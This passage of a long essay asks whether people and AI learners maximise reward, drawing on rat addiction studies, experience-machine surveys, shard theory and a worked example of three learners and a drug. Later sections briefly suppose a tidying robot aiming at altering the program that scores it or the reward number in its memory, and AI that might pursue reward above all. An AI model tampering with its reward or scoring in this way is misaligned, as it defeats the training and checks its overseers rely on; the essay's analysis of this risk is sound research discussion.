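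For many years, most animal experiments on addiction gave the animal a lever for the drug and hardly anything else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) gave rats one lever for cocaine and another for water sweetened with saccharin, and let them choose only one at a time. According to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, 94 per cent preferred the sweet water. Rats still preferred it at higher doses of cocaine, and after they had escalated their cocaine use, a hallmark of addiction. Some rats that had at first strongly preferred cocaine switched to the sweet water.

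A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, tested when rats would switch to cocaine by making them work up to 16 times as hard for sweet water as for the drug. It also found that a minority, fewer than 15 per cent of the rats with the heaviest past use, went on taking cocaine even when they were hungry and could have had sugar instead. Redish's model allows for such rats, since it predicts that alternatives become somewhat less attractive as use continues. It fits less well with the large majority, who gave up cocaine at once for something sweet despite having taken plenty of it.

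Company seems to draw rats away from drugs at least as well as sugar does. Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats gave up both heroin and methamphetamine for company. They did so whatever the dose, however long they had gone without the drug, and even if they scored high on a rat version of the psychiatric criteria for addiction. Choosing company also prevented the increase in methamphetamine craving that usually follows a period without the drug.

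The rats' preference for company over drugs weakened when they had to wait for their companion or when company came with a punishment. *What does a dollar mean to you* reports that in a later experiment with cocaine, all the rats chose company every time except under these conditions. Friendship between people also often involves waiting and occasional unpleasantness, whereas drugs usually act quickly.

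Other experiments show that company doesn't always protect an animal. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, mice that had learned to prefer a place where they got cocaine lost the preference after four 15-minute sessions with another mouse in a different place. Four more sessions of cocaine brought it back. *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats* describes a situation closer to that of a teenager whose friends all smoke. The rats had company and cocaine at the same time, and the company encouraged them to take more.

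The best-known experiment of this kind is also one of the least reliable. In the late 1970s Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University built Rat Park, a large enclosure where rats lived together with space to explore and things to play with. These rats drank less morphine solution than rats that lived alone in small cages. Later attempts to repeat the result were less successful. In 1996 Bruce Petrie found no consistent advantage for the rats in the better housing, and suspected that this was because his rats differed genetically from the original ones. Venniro told Addiction Professional, a trade publication, that his method is completely different. His rats chose between a drug and a companion, whereas Alexander compared rats kept in different housing.

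In the laboratory, people choose cocaine less often when they are offered more money instead. Clinics offer a similar choice by paying people, often in vouchers, for drug-free urine samples. A 2021 meta-analysis of 23 trials by Meredith Ginley and colleagues found that people who had received such payments had about 22 per cent higher odds of being abstinent than people who had received other treatments, typically some six months after the payments stopped. That is a modest benefit, and many people in these programmes carry on using. Still, we wouldn't expect vouchers to have any effect on someone who valued the drug above everything else.

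All these alternatives are also rewards, so a rat that gives up heroin for company may be taking the larger reward. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, researchers identified the neurons that became active when rats met young companions. Rats then worked to switch those neurons on directly, with no companion present. At least part of the appeal of company therefore comes from a signal that an experimenter can produce without it. Nobody has reported whether a rat would choose that signal over an actual companion, which would be the more interesting test.

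### Drugs that make people want alcohol less

Doctors may also be able to weaken a desire without offering anything in its place. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, treat diabetes and obesity. Some patients who took them to lose weight noticed that they had also lost interest in drinking alcohol.

The evidence from trials is still limited. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, a 2026 review, counts only three published randomised trials. In the first, 127 people seeking treatment for alcohol problems received either weekly exenatide, an older drug of this kind, or a placebo, and only 58 completed the trial. Exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking overall, though it seemed to help patients with obesity. According to *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, exenatide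 also weakened the brain's response to alcohol-related cues in the ventral striatum and the septal area, the region that Heath's most eager patients liked to stimulate.

The semaglutide trial, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), had 48 participants and lasted nine weeks. People on low doses drank less when researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory. In everyday life they craved it less and had fewer drinks on days when they drank, but the number of days they drank did not fall. They also lost about 5 per cent of their body weight, so the drug was reducing their appetite for food too. Semaglutide often causes nausea, which also puts people off drinking, although the side effects in this trial were mostly mild. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists larger trials, one with 270 participants, that should give a clearer answer.

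If the effect holds up, a man could find that he no longer much wants his usual third beer, even though his opinion of beer hasn't changed. This would show that changing the reward system can change what people want, much as salt hunger changed what Robinson and Berridge's rats wanted. It wouldn't tell us whether the man had wanted the beer or the reward signal, because weakening the signal could reduce either want.

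The decision to enter a trial is more informative. Someone who wanted only what alcohol gives him would have no reason to volunteer for a drug that might spoil it. A drinker might volunteer because he expected sobriety to bring more reward overall, or because his wife had threatened to leave. But many people with addictions say they want to be rid of the craving itself, much as Portenoy's patient sometimes wanted to be rid of her stimulator.

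### Capture as the rule or the exception

Addiction is clear evidence that a brain that learns from reward can end up pursuing a source of reward at the expense of nearly everything else the person cares about. It happens without surgically implanted electrodes, and mostly to people who were not ill in the way that Heath's patients were. Even a rate of 15 or 20 per cent would be alarming in a system that someone relied on.

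The drugs' own limitations may also partly explain the low rates. A dose of cocaine wears off quickly, the next one costs money, and repeated use dulls the effect. Most people who try a drug take it only a few times, so Redish's error would have had little time to build up in them. Many more of the people who tried a drug without these drawbacks might become addicted, but we can't estimate how many from the surveys.

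But most users of existing drugs don't come to live for them, and how often it happens depends a good deal on what else is available. The animal experiments are the best evidence that alternatives matter, because they change the alternatives while keeping the drug the same. Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that direct access to the reward signal beats everything else. The soldiers' recovery supports the same conclusion, though its cause is less certain.

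This is weaker evidence against the idea that people maximise reward than it may seem. A reward-maximiser should turn down cocaine if her job and close friends bring her more reward in the long run. An addict may be worse at maximising reward than she is, as in Redish's model, where he keeps choosing a drug that rewards him less than the life he gave up for it. We also can't learn much about someone's attitude to reward from her refusal of heroin, because she may be trying to avoid withdrawal, debt and the risk of prison. Philosophers have tried to remove those harms by imagining a machine that would supply the experiences of a good life.

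## Whether people would choose pleasure over reality

In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists stimulate the user's brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. She can choose a whole lifetime of these experiences in advance. Nozick expected most people to refuse. If they do, he argued, they must care about something besides how their lives feel from the inside, such as really writing the novel.

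Nozick tried to rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which trustworthy aliens supply the machines and anyone can have one, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others. Users forget that they chose the machine, so they can enjoy their successes without knowing they are fake.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. But it also bears on psychological hedonism, the view that people want their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and want everything else only as a means to these. On this view, the woman who goes out for pizza wants her friends' company only because she enjoys it, and would swap it for something she enjoyed more. Psychological hedonism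 is a claim about everyone, so it would be false if even a few people turned down a machine they believed would give them more pleasure.

### What people say they would choose

Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 84 per cent preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2014). Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter wording and found that 71 per cent preferred reality.

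Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking American students to imagine that a man tells them they have spent their whole lives in an experience machine because of a mix-up. They can go back to reality or stay. If they stay, the man promises to erase their memory of the conversation (quoted in McConnell Center, *a response to experience machine*, 2022).

De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent of them chose to leave the machine, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Only 13 per cent of those told they were really in a maximum security prison chose to leave, compared with 50 per cent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students, so 13 per cent is three people, and the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one person.

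De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. If students prefer whichever life they already have, their refusal of Nozick's machine is weak evidence that they value reality. But status quo bias does little to support psychological hedonism, because someone who turns down a more pleasant life because she prefers her present one is still turning down greater pleasure. The students who refused to become millionaires in Monaco may have done this, unless they thought the new life would make them lonely.

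People who leave the machine lose everyone they know, so they could reasonably worry about loneliness. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59 per cent chose to stay. Basil Smith (2011) surveyed a more varied group from two countries and put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71 per cent chose to stay. Those who stayed may have cared more about keeping their relationships than about keeping things the same.

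Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without knowing it. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked about 80 students which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 54.5 per cent said the machine.

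That is roughly 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's machine, but the status quo explains only part of the difference. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a set of workshop slides, Weijers attributes 16 points to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making the status quo neutral. Choosing for a stranger removes a bias, but it also changes the question. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Similarly, a father might advise a stranger to take a well-paid job abroad that he would refuse himself because he would miss his children.

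Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that people can value reality for its own sake and still think Boris should take the machine, if they think the extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this, since far more students chose the machine over a real life in prison than over one in Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life.

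Rowland's participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. It also argues that anyone less than certain of hedonism should choose reality here, because they lose nothing by it and reality might be worth something. However, Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The second criticism is weaker against a claim about motives, because someone who wanted only pleasure would have no reason to choose reality, even to break a tie. But Rowland asked what was best for Boris, and people can judge that something is good for a stranger without being much motivated by it themselves.

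Weijers then tested how much relationships matter, using two online surveys of Americans. In the first, 42 per cent of 140 people accepted a machine that would make their experiences vastly more enjoyable. In the second, participants were told that their family and friends had all entered their own machines, so they would have no contact with them whether or not they accepted. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent of 101 people. Much of the apparent preference for reality therefore seems to be a preference for being with particular people. This is still a problem for psychological hedonism, because both machines offered enhanced versions of those people, whose company would presumably have been at least as enjoyable as that of the real people.

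### Distrust of the machine

A hedonist who expected the machine to break down would have a good reason to refuse it. Of the students who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's first survey, 34 per cent gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, such as doubting that the machine would work. Another 9 per cent said that coming out every two years, as Nozick's 1974 version requires, would be depressing, which is also a reason a hedonist could give. Without these two groups, about 38 students still refused and 13 accepted.

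Others refused because people depended on them, even though Nozick had told readers to ignore this. Guido Löhr found that philosophers also gave this reason. One wrote about being unable to ignore "my husband and son". Such answers disregard the instructions for a question about well-being, but they are quite useful as evidence about motives, since they suggest that some people can't set aside their concern for their families even when told to.

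*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations for refusing the machine. Entering it for life is about as large and irreversible a decision as anyone could make, and a cautious person might refuse without thinking that reality has any special value. Caution explains refusals less well when people have already tried the machine, as in Weijers's later stories, but participants only imagine having tried it, which is not very reassuring.

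### The hedonist's reply

Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that even a sincere refusal could come from a desire for pleasure. He thinks pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. In his view, people learn to care about real friends and achievements because these have generally brought them pleasure, and they go on caring when a philosopher describes a case in which that link no longer holds.

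Such desires may well arise this way, and the experiments on food and company suggest something similar about reward. But knowing how a desire began would not tell us what it is now for. A man who came to love his daughter partly because he enjoyed her company can now want her to be happy after his death, when he will feel nothing.

A hedonist can also say that people refuse because the thought of refusing is more pleasant. A woman feels dreadful when she imagines leaving her daughter for a tank, and relieved when she imagines staying. On this view, she refuses in order to feel better now, much as someone afraid of the dentist puts off an appointment that would spare her more pain later.

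The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson took this reply seriously in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They do not accept psychological hedonism, but they doubt that behaviour alone can refute it. Whenever a choice seems to show concern for something other than pleasure, a hedonist can point to the pleasure of making it or the guilt of not making it. Suppose we offered the woman a pill to remove her distress about leaving to enter the machine. If she refused the pill as well, the hedonist could say that the thought of taking it upset her.

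Sober and Wilson instead argued from evolution. A parent who wants her child to be well for the child's own sake, they said, would help more reliably than one who helps only to improve her own feelings, because the second parent's motive fails whenever the feelings don't come. They concluded that natural selection is more likely to have produced the first kind of parent. The argument depends on how often those feelings would be absent, which nobody has measured.

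But if people choose whatever is most pleasant to think about now, as the hedonist replies, we can't predict that they will choose the life with the most pleasure in it. The woman, for example, gives up decades of bliss to avoid a few minutes of guilt. Psychological hedonism could still be true, but it would give us no reason to expect people to enter the machine.

### A pizza and a proof

Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself. This need not contradict most people's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine. Someone can consistently prefer pleasure to pizza but her friends to pleasure, so she could accept Turner's offer, which only deprives her of a dinner, and still refuse a machine that would make her lose her friends.

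None of these surveys asked Turner's question. Hindriks and Douven came nearest when they replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, perhaps as amphetamines or cocaine do. Someone who takes it still sees her real friends, although her happiness may not fit what is happening to them. Some of the increase may be because people are used to pills, but the result still fits Turner's guess that many people will take pleasure on its own when they don't have to give up much for it.

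A reader of one of Steven Byrnes's essays raised a less trivial case, suggesting that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel as if she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Byrnes replied that it depends on exactly what the drug does. Evolution can't have made proving this conjecture a built-in reward, so he guesses that her ambition grew out of rewards for satisfying curiosity and for being admired. He then imagines how she would respond to several offers.

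She would happily take a pill that led her to work out something important and win admiration for it, even though she would expect to solve a problem other than the Riemann hypothesis. She would refuse a pill that gave her a false memory of the proof, because she would not really have understood anything or impressed anyone. She would also refuse one that gave her only the good feeling, because it would sound to her like cocaine. Byrnes thinks she might accept if someone offered to tell her the proof secretly and let her take the credit, since at least some people would. Others would not enjoy admiration they had got by cheating.

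The false memory is much like Nozick's machine, and Byrnes's guess about it matches what most people say about the machine. His guess about the good feeling alone is less certain, since about half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents accepted a pill of roughly this kind. The comparison with cocaine brings in addiction and ill health, which would put off a hedonist too. The false memory is the better test because the mathematician would be just as proud of a proof she only seemed to remember, so if she refuses it, she must want more than the pride.

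### From pleasure to the reward signal

These answers are fairly good evidence that people value pleasure and that many also value other things, especially the people they love. They are much weaker evidence about whether people value the reward signal, because respondents weren't asked about it. Most people probably assume that the machine would supply whatever their brains find rewarding. But if dopamine responds to surprise, a life of expected triumphs might be delightful and still produce only a modest signal, so someone who wanted the signal itself might get more of it from an electrode in the brain.

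Inglis's "universal pure pleasure machine" (2021) is closer to an electrode. Every sentient being is connected to one, and it produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to bring about, and 5.3 per cent said yes. But the question was about everybody's future, so people who would use such a machine themselves could still have said no. The machine also offers pleasure rather than the reward signal itself.

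A researcher using a questionnaire to apply Turner's test for a reward optimiser would have to assume that people know which option would give them more of the signal, and that they would do what they say. Smith doubted the second assumption because someone filling in a form is not facing a real machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people may reason better about what is good when they are calm. That is a fair reason to use the surveys as evidence about well-being, but it makes them less useful for predicting behaviour. Portenoy's patient, for example, might have answered differently on different days if asked whether she wanted to keep her stimulator.

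## Why most people do not wirehead

Few people who take addictive drugs make them the centre of their lives, and hardly anyone asks a surgeon to implant an electrode to stimulate the brain's reward system. If human brains learn from reward, this restraint needs an explanation, and AI researchers and philosophers have suggested several. People may learn to want things in the world rather than the reward that comes with them. They may never have tried the strongest sources of reward, or they may avoid them on purpose because they don't want to change. The effect of each source may wear off. Or the drawbacks of wireheading may be too great, in which case people could be reward-maximisers who have judged that it isn't worth it.

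More than one of these could be true, but they predict different behaviour if wireheading ever became cheap and safe.

### Credit for thoughts about pizza

Turner's explanation relies on credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. In his story, a woman leaves work thinking that it will be fun to see her friends. She notices that the pizza shop is nearby, goes in, orders, and reaches for her wallet. When the slice is in front of her and she is hungry, she takes a bite. The taste triggers the reward signal, and her brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, making them more likely to recur in similar situations.

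All these thoughts are about things in the world, such as her friends, the shop and the slice. None is about reward, so her brain has no thought about reward to strengthen. After enough evenings like this, she wants to see her friends and eat pizza, even if she has never heard of dopamine. Turner adds that reward can also produce new thoughts, such as that she shouldn't buy pizza when she is mostly full.

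Turner then changes the story so that the woman thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" as she eats. When the reward arrives, some of the credit goes to that thought. In future she is more likely to choose things because she expects them to be rewarding, and if this keeps happening she will come to want reward for its own sake. Turner thinks this would eventually lead towards wireheading. But she is probably also thinking about the shop door and the menu, so some of the credit still goes to thoughts about the world.

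Turner and Quintin Pope extended this account to human values in general. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. The result is what Pope and Turner call a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. A person's fondness for her friends may affect her a great deal on a Friday evening and hardly at all while she fills in a tax return.

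Byrnes has a similar rule that, as a first approximation, the brain credits a reward to whatever someone is thinking when it arrives. That credit can be misplaced, as in a story he repeats from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. She felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but later that evening discovered she was coming down with flu. The brain can likewise credit a friend for a pleasant evening without ever crediting the dopamine.

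Byrnes also thinks that the first cue found to predict a reward tends to keep the credit for it, as in the blocking experiments. A woman who first reads about dopamine at twenty has already spent twenty years learning that friends, food and music predict reward.

On this account, what people want depends on what they were thinking about when things went well. Someone who keeps checking how much she is enjoying herself should become more pleasure-seeking over the years than an equally happy person who pays attention to the people she is with. Turner cites no experiment on this, and one would be hard to run, since people who already care most about pleasure presumably think about it most. Steinberg and colleagues' experiment on rats is at least consistent with his account, because the rats learned to visit the sugar port even though a laser caused their bursts of dopamine.

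Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, then to work out where it might be. The essay *shard theory is it true for humans* argues that this resembles conditioning and leaves out "top-down" influences on what people value. An adult who finds out that a friend has been stealing from her can lose her fondness for him at once, without first having unpleasant experiences with him. Robinson and Berridge's salt-starved rats also wanted the lever before it had ever benefited them. So stored credit can't fully explain what people want, and someone could in principle reason her way into wanting reward, for example by becoming convinced that nothing else matters.

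### Actions nobody has tried

Rewards can't strengthen an action that a person has never taken. Byrnes points out that people get addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading about it. He says that he has never used it himself. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved, and reading neuroscience papers about how cocaine works hasn't changed this.

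Some mathematical results seem to imply that learners will wirehead, because they prove that certain learners end up with the policy that gets the most reward. Turner illustrates this with value iteration, a method in which a learner keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly updates each entry from the situations it leads to. Suppose a drug worth 50 is ten days' journey away, and each day's delay multiplies its value by 0.99. After enough updates, the learner values setting out for the drug at 50 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 45, so it sets out unless staying at home is worth more.

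But a learner would have to try everything to fill in such a table from experience. Byrnes notes that for a person this would include dropping an anvil on her own head. Nobody explores like that, so these proofs don't show that people will end up maximising reward.

If people don't wirehead because they have never experienced the reward, they should feel little desire for a drug until they have tried it. That seems broadly right for cocaine and electrodes. It is less true of other rewards, since teenagers want sex before they have had any. Inexperience also can't explain why most people who have tried a drug don't become dependent on it. It better explains why healthy people don't crave an electrode.

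### Avoiding a drug to stay the same person

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", which means the agent avoids a situation on purpose because it would change what the agent wants. To do this, the agent has to understand itself well enough to predict the change.

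Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses, even if he believes everything he hears about the bliss, because once he was at peace he would stop working on disarmament. Turner explains people's reluctance to wirehead in the same way. They have learned to care about things such as dogs, and they can see that they would stop caring about them after wireheading.

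A person might refuse heroin because they find the idea very tempting, or find it so unappealing that they need no reason to refuse. *Reorienting risk to resilience*, a study of street-involved young people, includes a clear case of the first. One participant claimed to have "an extremely addictive personality" and expected to like injecting drugs and keep doing it, "so that's why I won't do it". Others gave simpler reasons, such as being terrified of needles.

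Foresight protects people from addiction only if they can predict it, which is why Turner recommends keeping cocaine away from young children until they can understand the consequences of addiction. Adults can also predict wrongly. A man who expects to smoke only at parties has no reason to refuse his first cigarette for fear of addiction.

Byrnes thinks people resist some changes to what they want and accept others. They call some changes "brainwashing", and he mentions radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. But people are often pleased with how their desires have changed over the decades and call it getting wiser, although he grants that they may be making the best of something they couldn't prevent. Couples also have babies knowing that a baby will change their priorities. So someone who refuses heroin to protect her values must object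 to the particular change heroin would cause, presumably because it would leave her caring less about nearly everything else.

In the discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter doubted that avoidance could protect a person's values for long. It might work if reward diverged from what she values only in rare and dramatic cases, such as heroin, but in ordinary life the two diverge slightly all the time. For example, a woman's kindest friend may be a little dull and her wittiest friend unreliable, and she can't avoid every evening on which the witty one is more rewarding. Byrnes replied that a slightly more rewarding habit doesn't always replace an old one, because other features of a learning system can favour the old habit. The commenter is probably right that such evenings gradually change whom she wants to see. But a woman who drifts from one friend to another still wants a friend, and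 that drift alone wouldn't make her want the reward signal.

### Three learners and a drug

A small example shows how inexperience and foresight differ. Suppose a learner gets a reward of 8 from friends and 5 from work on an ordinary day, for a total of 13. A day on a drug gives 50 but leaves no time for friends or work. The learner has never tried the drug, so it initially values the drug at 0.

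If the learner always does what it currently values most, it repeats its ordinary day forever. It collects 365 × 13 = 4,745 units of reward in a year when it could have had 365 × 50 = 18,250. It avoids the drug without objecting to it or using any willpower.

Now suppose that a learner has a 1 per cent chance each day of trying something new, and that the drug is the only new thing available. The chance that it tries the drug within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent, and by the 69th day it is more likely than not to have done so. At a learning rate of 0.5, a single dose raises the drug's value from 0 to 25. This is more than 13, so the learner takes the drug again the next day and keeps taking it.

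A third learner can plan. It knows that the drug would give it a reward of 50 a day, and that after one dose it would stop wanting anything else. But it judges possible futures by what it values now, which is friends and work.

| | A year of friends and work | A year on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 4,745 | 18,250 |
| Score by the planner's present values | 4,745 | 0 |

The planner declines the drug and would decline even a free sample, whereas the learner that never explores would be addicted after one dose.

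Real people also give pleasure some weight. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive (wanting more reward if other things are equal) from a strong one (being willing to do anything to get it). He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. If the planner in the example has a weak drive that adds *w* points for each unit of reward, whatever the source, an ordinary day scores 13 + 13*w* and a day on the drug scores 50*w*. The planner then takes the drug only if *w* is more than 13 ÷ 37, or about 0.35.

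That is a comfortable margin, but it shrinks as the drug gets stronger. If the drug gave 500 a day, the planner would take it whenever *w* was above 0.027. Byrnes says that avoiding a strong wireheading drive is "trivial and automatic", because the brain only has to have given credit once to something other than reward. This is correct by his definition, since someone who cares even slightly about her cat would not do absolutely anything for reward. But she could still neglect the cat for a good enough electrode.

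### How reward can produce other aims

The planner wants friends and work even though it learned to want them from reward. Leo Gao, an AI researcher (leogao in the earlier argument about moths), thinks this isn't strange. He separates the learning process, which favours policies that get high reward, from the policies themselves, which can have other aims. In people, the learning process is the reward circuitry and the policy is the rest of the brain. When someone says "I don't want an electrode", "I" refers to the policy.

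Gao also doubts that a policy could want reward as such, because a learner and its reward are both physical things in the same world. Consider a robot that gets reward for tidying a room. Its policy might aim at a tidy room, at altering the program that scores tidiness, at putting a large number in the part of its memory that stores the score, or at making a particular transistor misfire. Any of these could earn a high reward, and each aim concerns some part of the outside world. A robot that cared about the number in its memory might still care about it after someone disconnected that memory from the learning process. Similarly, a man who wants more dopamine in his ventral striatum wants to change a physical thing, as does someone who wants a tidier garden.

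Gao agrees with Turner that learning from reward doesn't by itself make an agent aim at reward, but he thinks wireheading is still possible, and likely if the learning process is powerful enough. He thinks people mostly avoid it because their reward circuitry is simple. The circuitry can't respond to electrodes until someone has one, and then it changes the rest of the brain so that the person wants the current. But the rest of the brain can plan ahead and keep such rewards out of reach. People become addicted when it fails to foresee the consequences.

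This explains how people can want friends, but not why they learned to want friends rather than a feeling. One of Byrnes's readers doubted that learning within a lifetime could reliably produce such wants. He suggested that a stupid learner rewarded for pressing a button would be content with videos of the button, while a cleverer one would care about the button itself. A slightly cleverer one still would notice the wire behind the button and start caring about that. He concluded that evolution must have determined which parts of reality we care about.

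Byrnes replied that understanding the wire doesn't make a learner want to touch it. Watching a video brings no reward, so the learner loses interest in videos. Cutting into the wall and shorting the wire would bring reward, but the learner has never done it, and it judges the plan by its existing fondness for the button. This seems right, provided the learner doesn't cut into the wall by accident. Evolution may well have helped keep people from wireheading too, but it is hard to tell how much, because everyone who declines an electrode has both an evolved brain and years of experience.

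Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes a different reason why people would not want the signal. In his view, reward signals are evidence of how good things are, much as signals from the eye are evidence of how far away things are. The mind tries to get what the signals are evidence of, which he calls "basic value". A signal from an electrode is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it comes from can discount it. The theory explains top-down changes in desire well. In his example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, without taking a bite.

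If people treated reward signals this way, learning how a pleasure is produced should often weaken the desire for it. Sometimes it does, but a smoker can know exactly what nicotine does to his brain and want a cigarette as much as ever. The theory allows for some failures. As de Font-Reaulx notes, if basic value depended on healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar, a person would never learn the right values. The smoker's problem is different because he already knows that the signal is misleading.

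### Satiety, tolerance and cost

The explanations so far assume that people want something other than reward. But satiety and tolerance would lead even someone who cared only about reward to move from one source to another. Pizza is less rewarding after the fourth slice, and repeated doses of a drug often have less effect.

Suppose each dose of the drug in the example gives 10 per cent less reward than the one before. All the doses the learner could take then add up to 50 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 500, about as much as 38 ordinary days. A reward-maximiser who would permanently lose her friends and her job should therefore refuse the first dose. If she could return to them afterwards, she should take the drug for thirteen days and stop when the next dose would give less than the 13 she gets from an ordinary day. Tolerance can explain why people don't spend their lives on one pleasure, but not why so many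 turn down Nozick's machine, which offers a lifetime of different experiences.

A reward-maximiser can refuse even a drug that keeps working, if it does her enough harm. In the example, the drug without tolerance gives her 37 more units of reward a day than ordinary life. If the harm takes away more than 37 a day on average, she should refuse the drug. She would then behave exactly like the planner that cares about friends and work.

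Young people often mention bad consequences when they explain why they avoid drugs. In *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults*, Swedish interviewees spoke of mental illness, losing control, links to organised crime, the reactions of family or a partner, and legal penalties. The students in *How to prevent alcohol and illicit drug use among students* mentioned their health, embarrassing themselves, their parents, schoolwork and sport. A reward-maximiser could give any of these reasons, and could even say she was afraid of addiction if she thought addicts ended up with less reward.

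Some of the students said they weren't interested, which is harder to explain by the downsides. A reward-maximiser who had heard about a reward of 50 ought to be interested, even if she decided it was too dangerous. Their answer sounds more like Byrnes's reaction to the thought of cocaine. But people also say "I'm not interested" when they don't want to discuss something with a researcher.

### A safe, free and legal pleasure

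A better test would offer people a stimulus that was safe, free and legal, never wore off and carried no stigma, but took up time they could spend on other things. The explanations predict different reactions to it.

| Reason people don't wirehead now | What they would do with such a stimulus |
|---|---|
| They have learned to want things in the world | Use it when it doesn't get in the way of those things |
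| They haven't tried it | Ignore it at first, but want it strongly after trying it |
| They foresee that it would change them | Refuse even a free sample |
| Existing rewards wear off | Use it far more than any existing pleasure |
| It costs too much | Use it as much as they can |

No such stimulus exists, but researchers can study what happens when one deterrent weakens. *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization* compares patients surveyed before and after cannabis became legal. About 75 per cent of each sample had not used it in the previous year. Users and non-users did not differ significantly in how much they feared a police investigation. The most common reason for not using cannabis was harm to mental health. Nearly a quarter of the abstainers said they feared addiction, compared with very few of the recent users.

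This suggests that most of these patients were not avoiding cannabis because of the law. It doesn't tell us much about the effect of drawbacks in general, because cannabis can still damage health, and people with mental disorders have more reason than most to worry about that. Cannabis also falls far short of a reward of 50. The patients' fear of addiction is consistent with foresight, but the survey didn't establish whether they feared caring less about other things or just feeling worse.

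The rats that gave up cocaine for sweet water, or heroin for company, may simply have taken the larger reward. They weren't trying to avoid prison, debt or their parents' disapproval, as a person might, and they probably weren't protecting their values either.

Patients with electrodes come closest to the ideal test, since they could press the button with almost no effort or expense and no risk of arrest. B-19 and Portenoy's patient behaved much as we would expect if such deterrents are what keep most people from wireheading. But they had already felt the current, so their behaviour fits equally well with the idea that inexperience protects people. Portenoy's patient may also have been protecting her old values when she asked others to limit her access. The modest request of the man in Tübingen, if sincere, is harder to reconcile with the explanation based on deterrents.

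Researchers could not ethically run the full experiment on healthy people, because some volunteers might never want to stop. They could still learn something by asking people whether they would take part. A reward-maximiser who believed the stimulus was safe and permanent would be eager to join. Someone who refused because she expected to like it too much, like the young person who wouldn't inject drugs, could not be a reward-maximiser.

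## Which human process AI training resembles

Training an AI with reward could resemble natural selection or learning within a human lifetime. If it is like natural selection, training scores correspond to descendants, and the AI might care little about them, just as a couple with two children may have little interest in having ten. If it is more like learning within a lifetime, the scores correspond to bursts of dopamine. The AI might then pursue reward above all else, like the rats that starved at the lever, or turn it down, like the many people who refuse cocaine.

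### How developers train a language model

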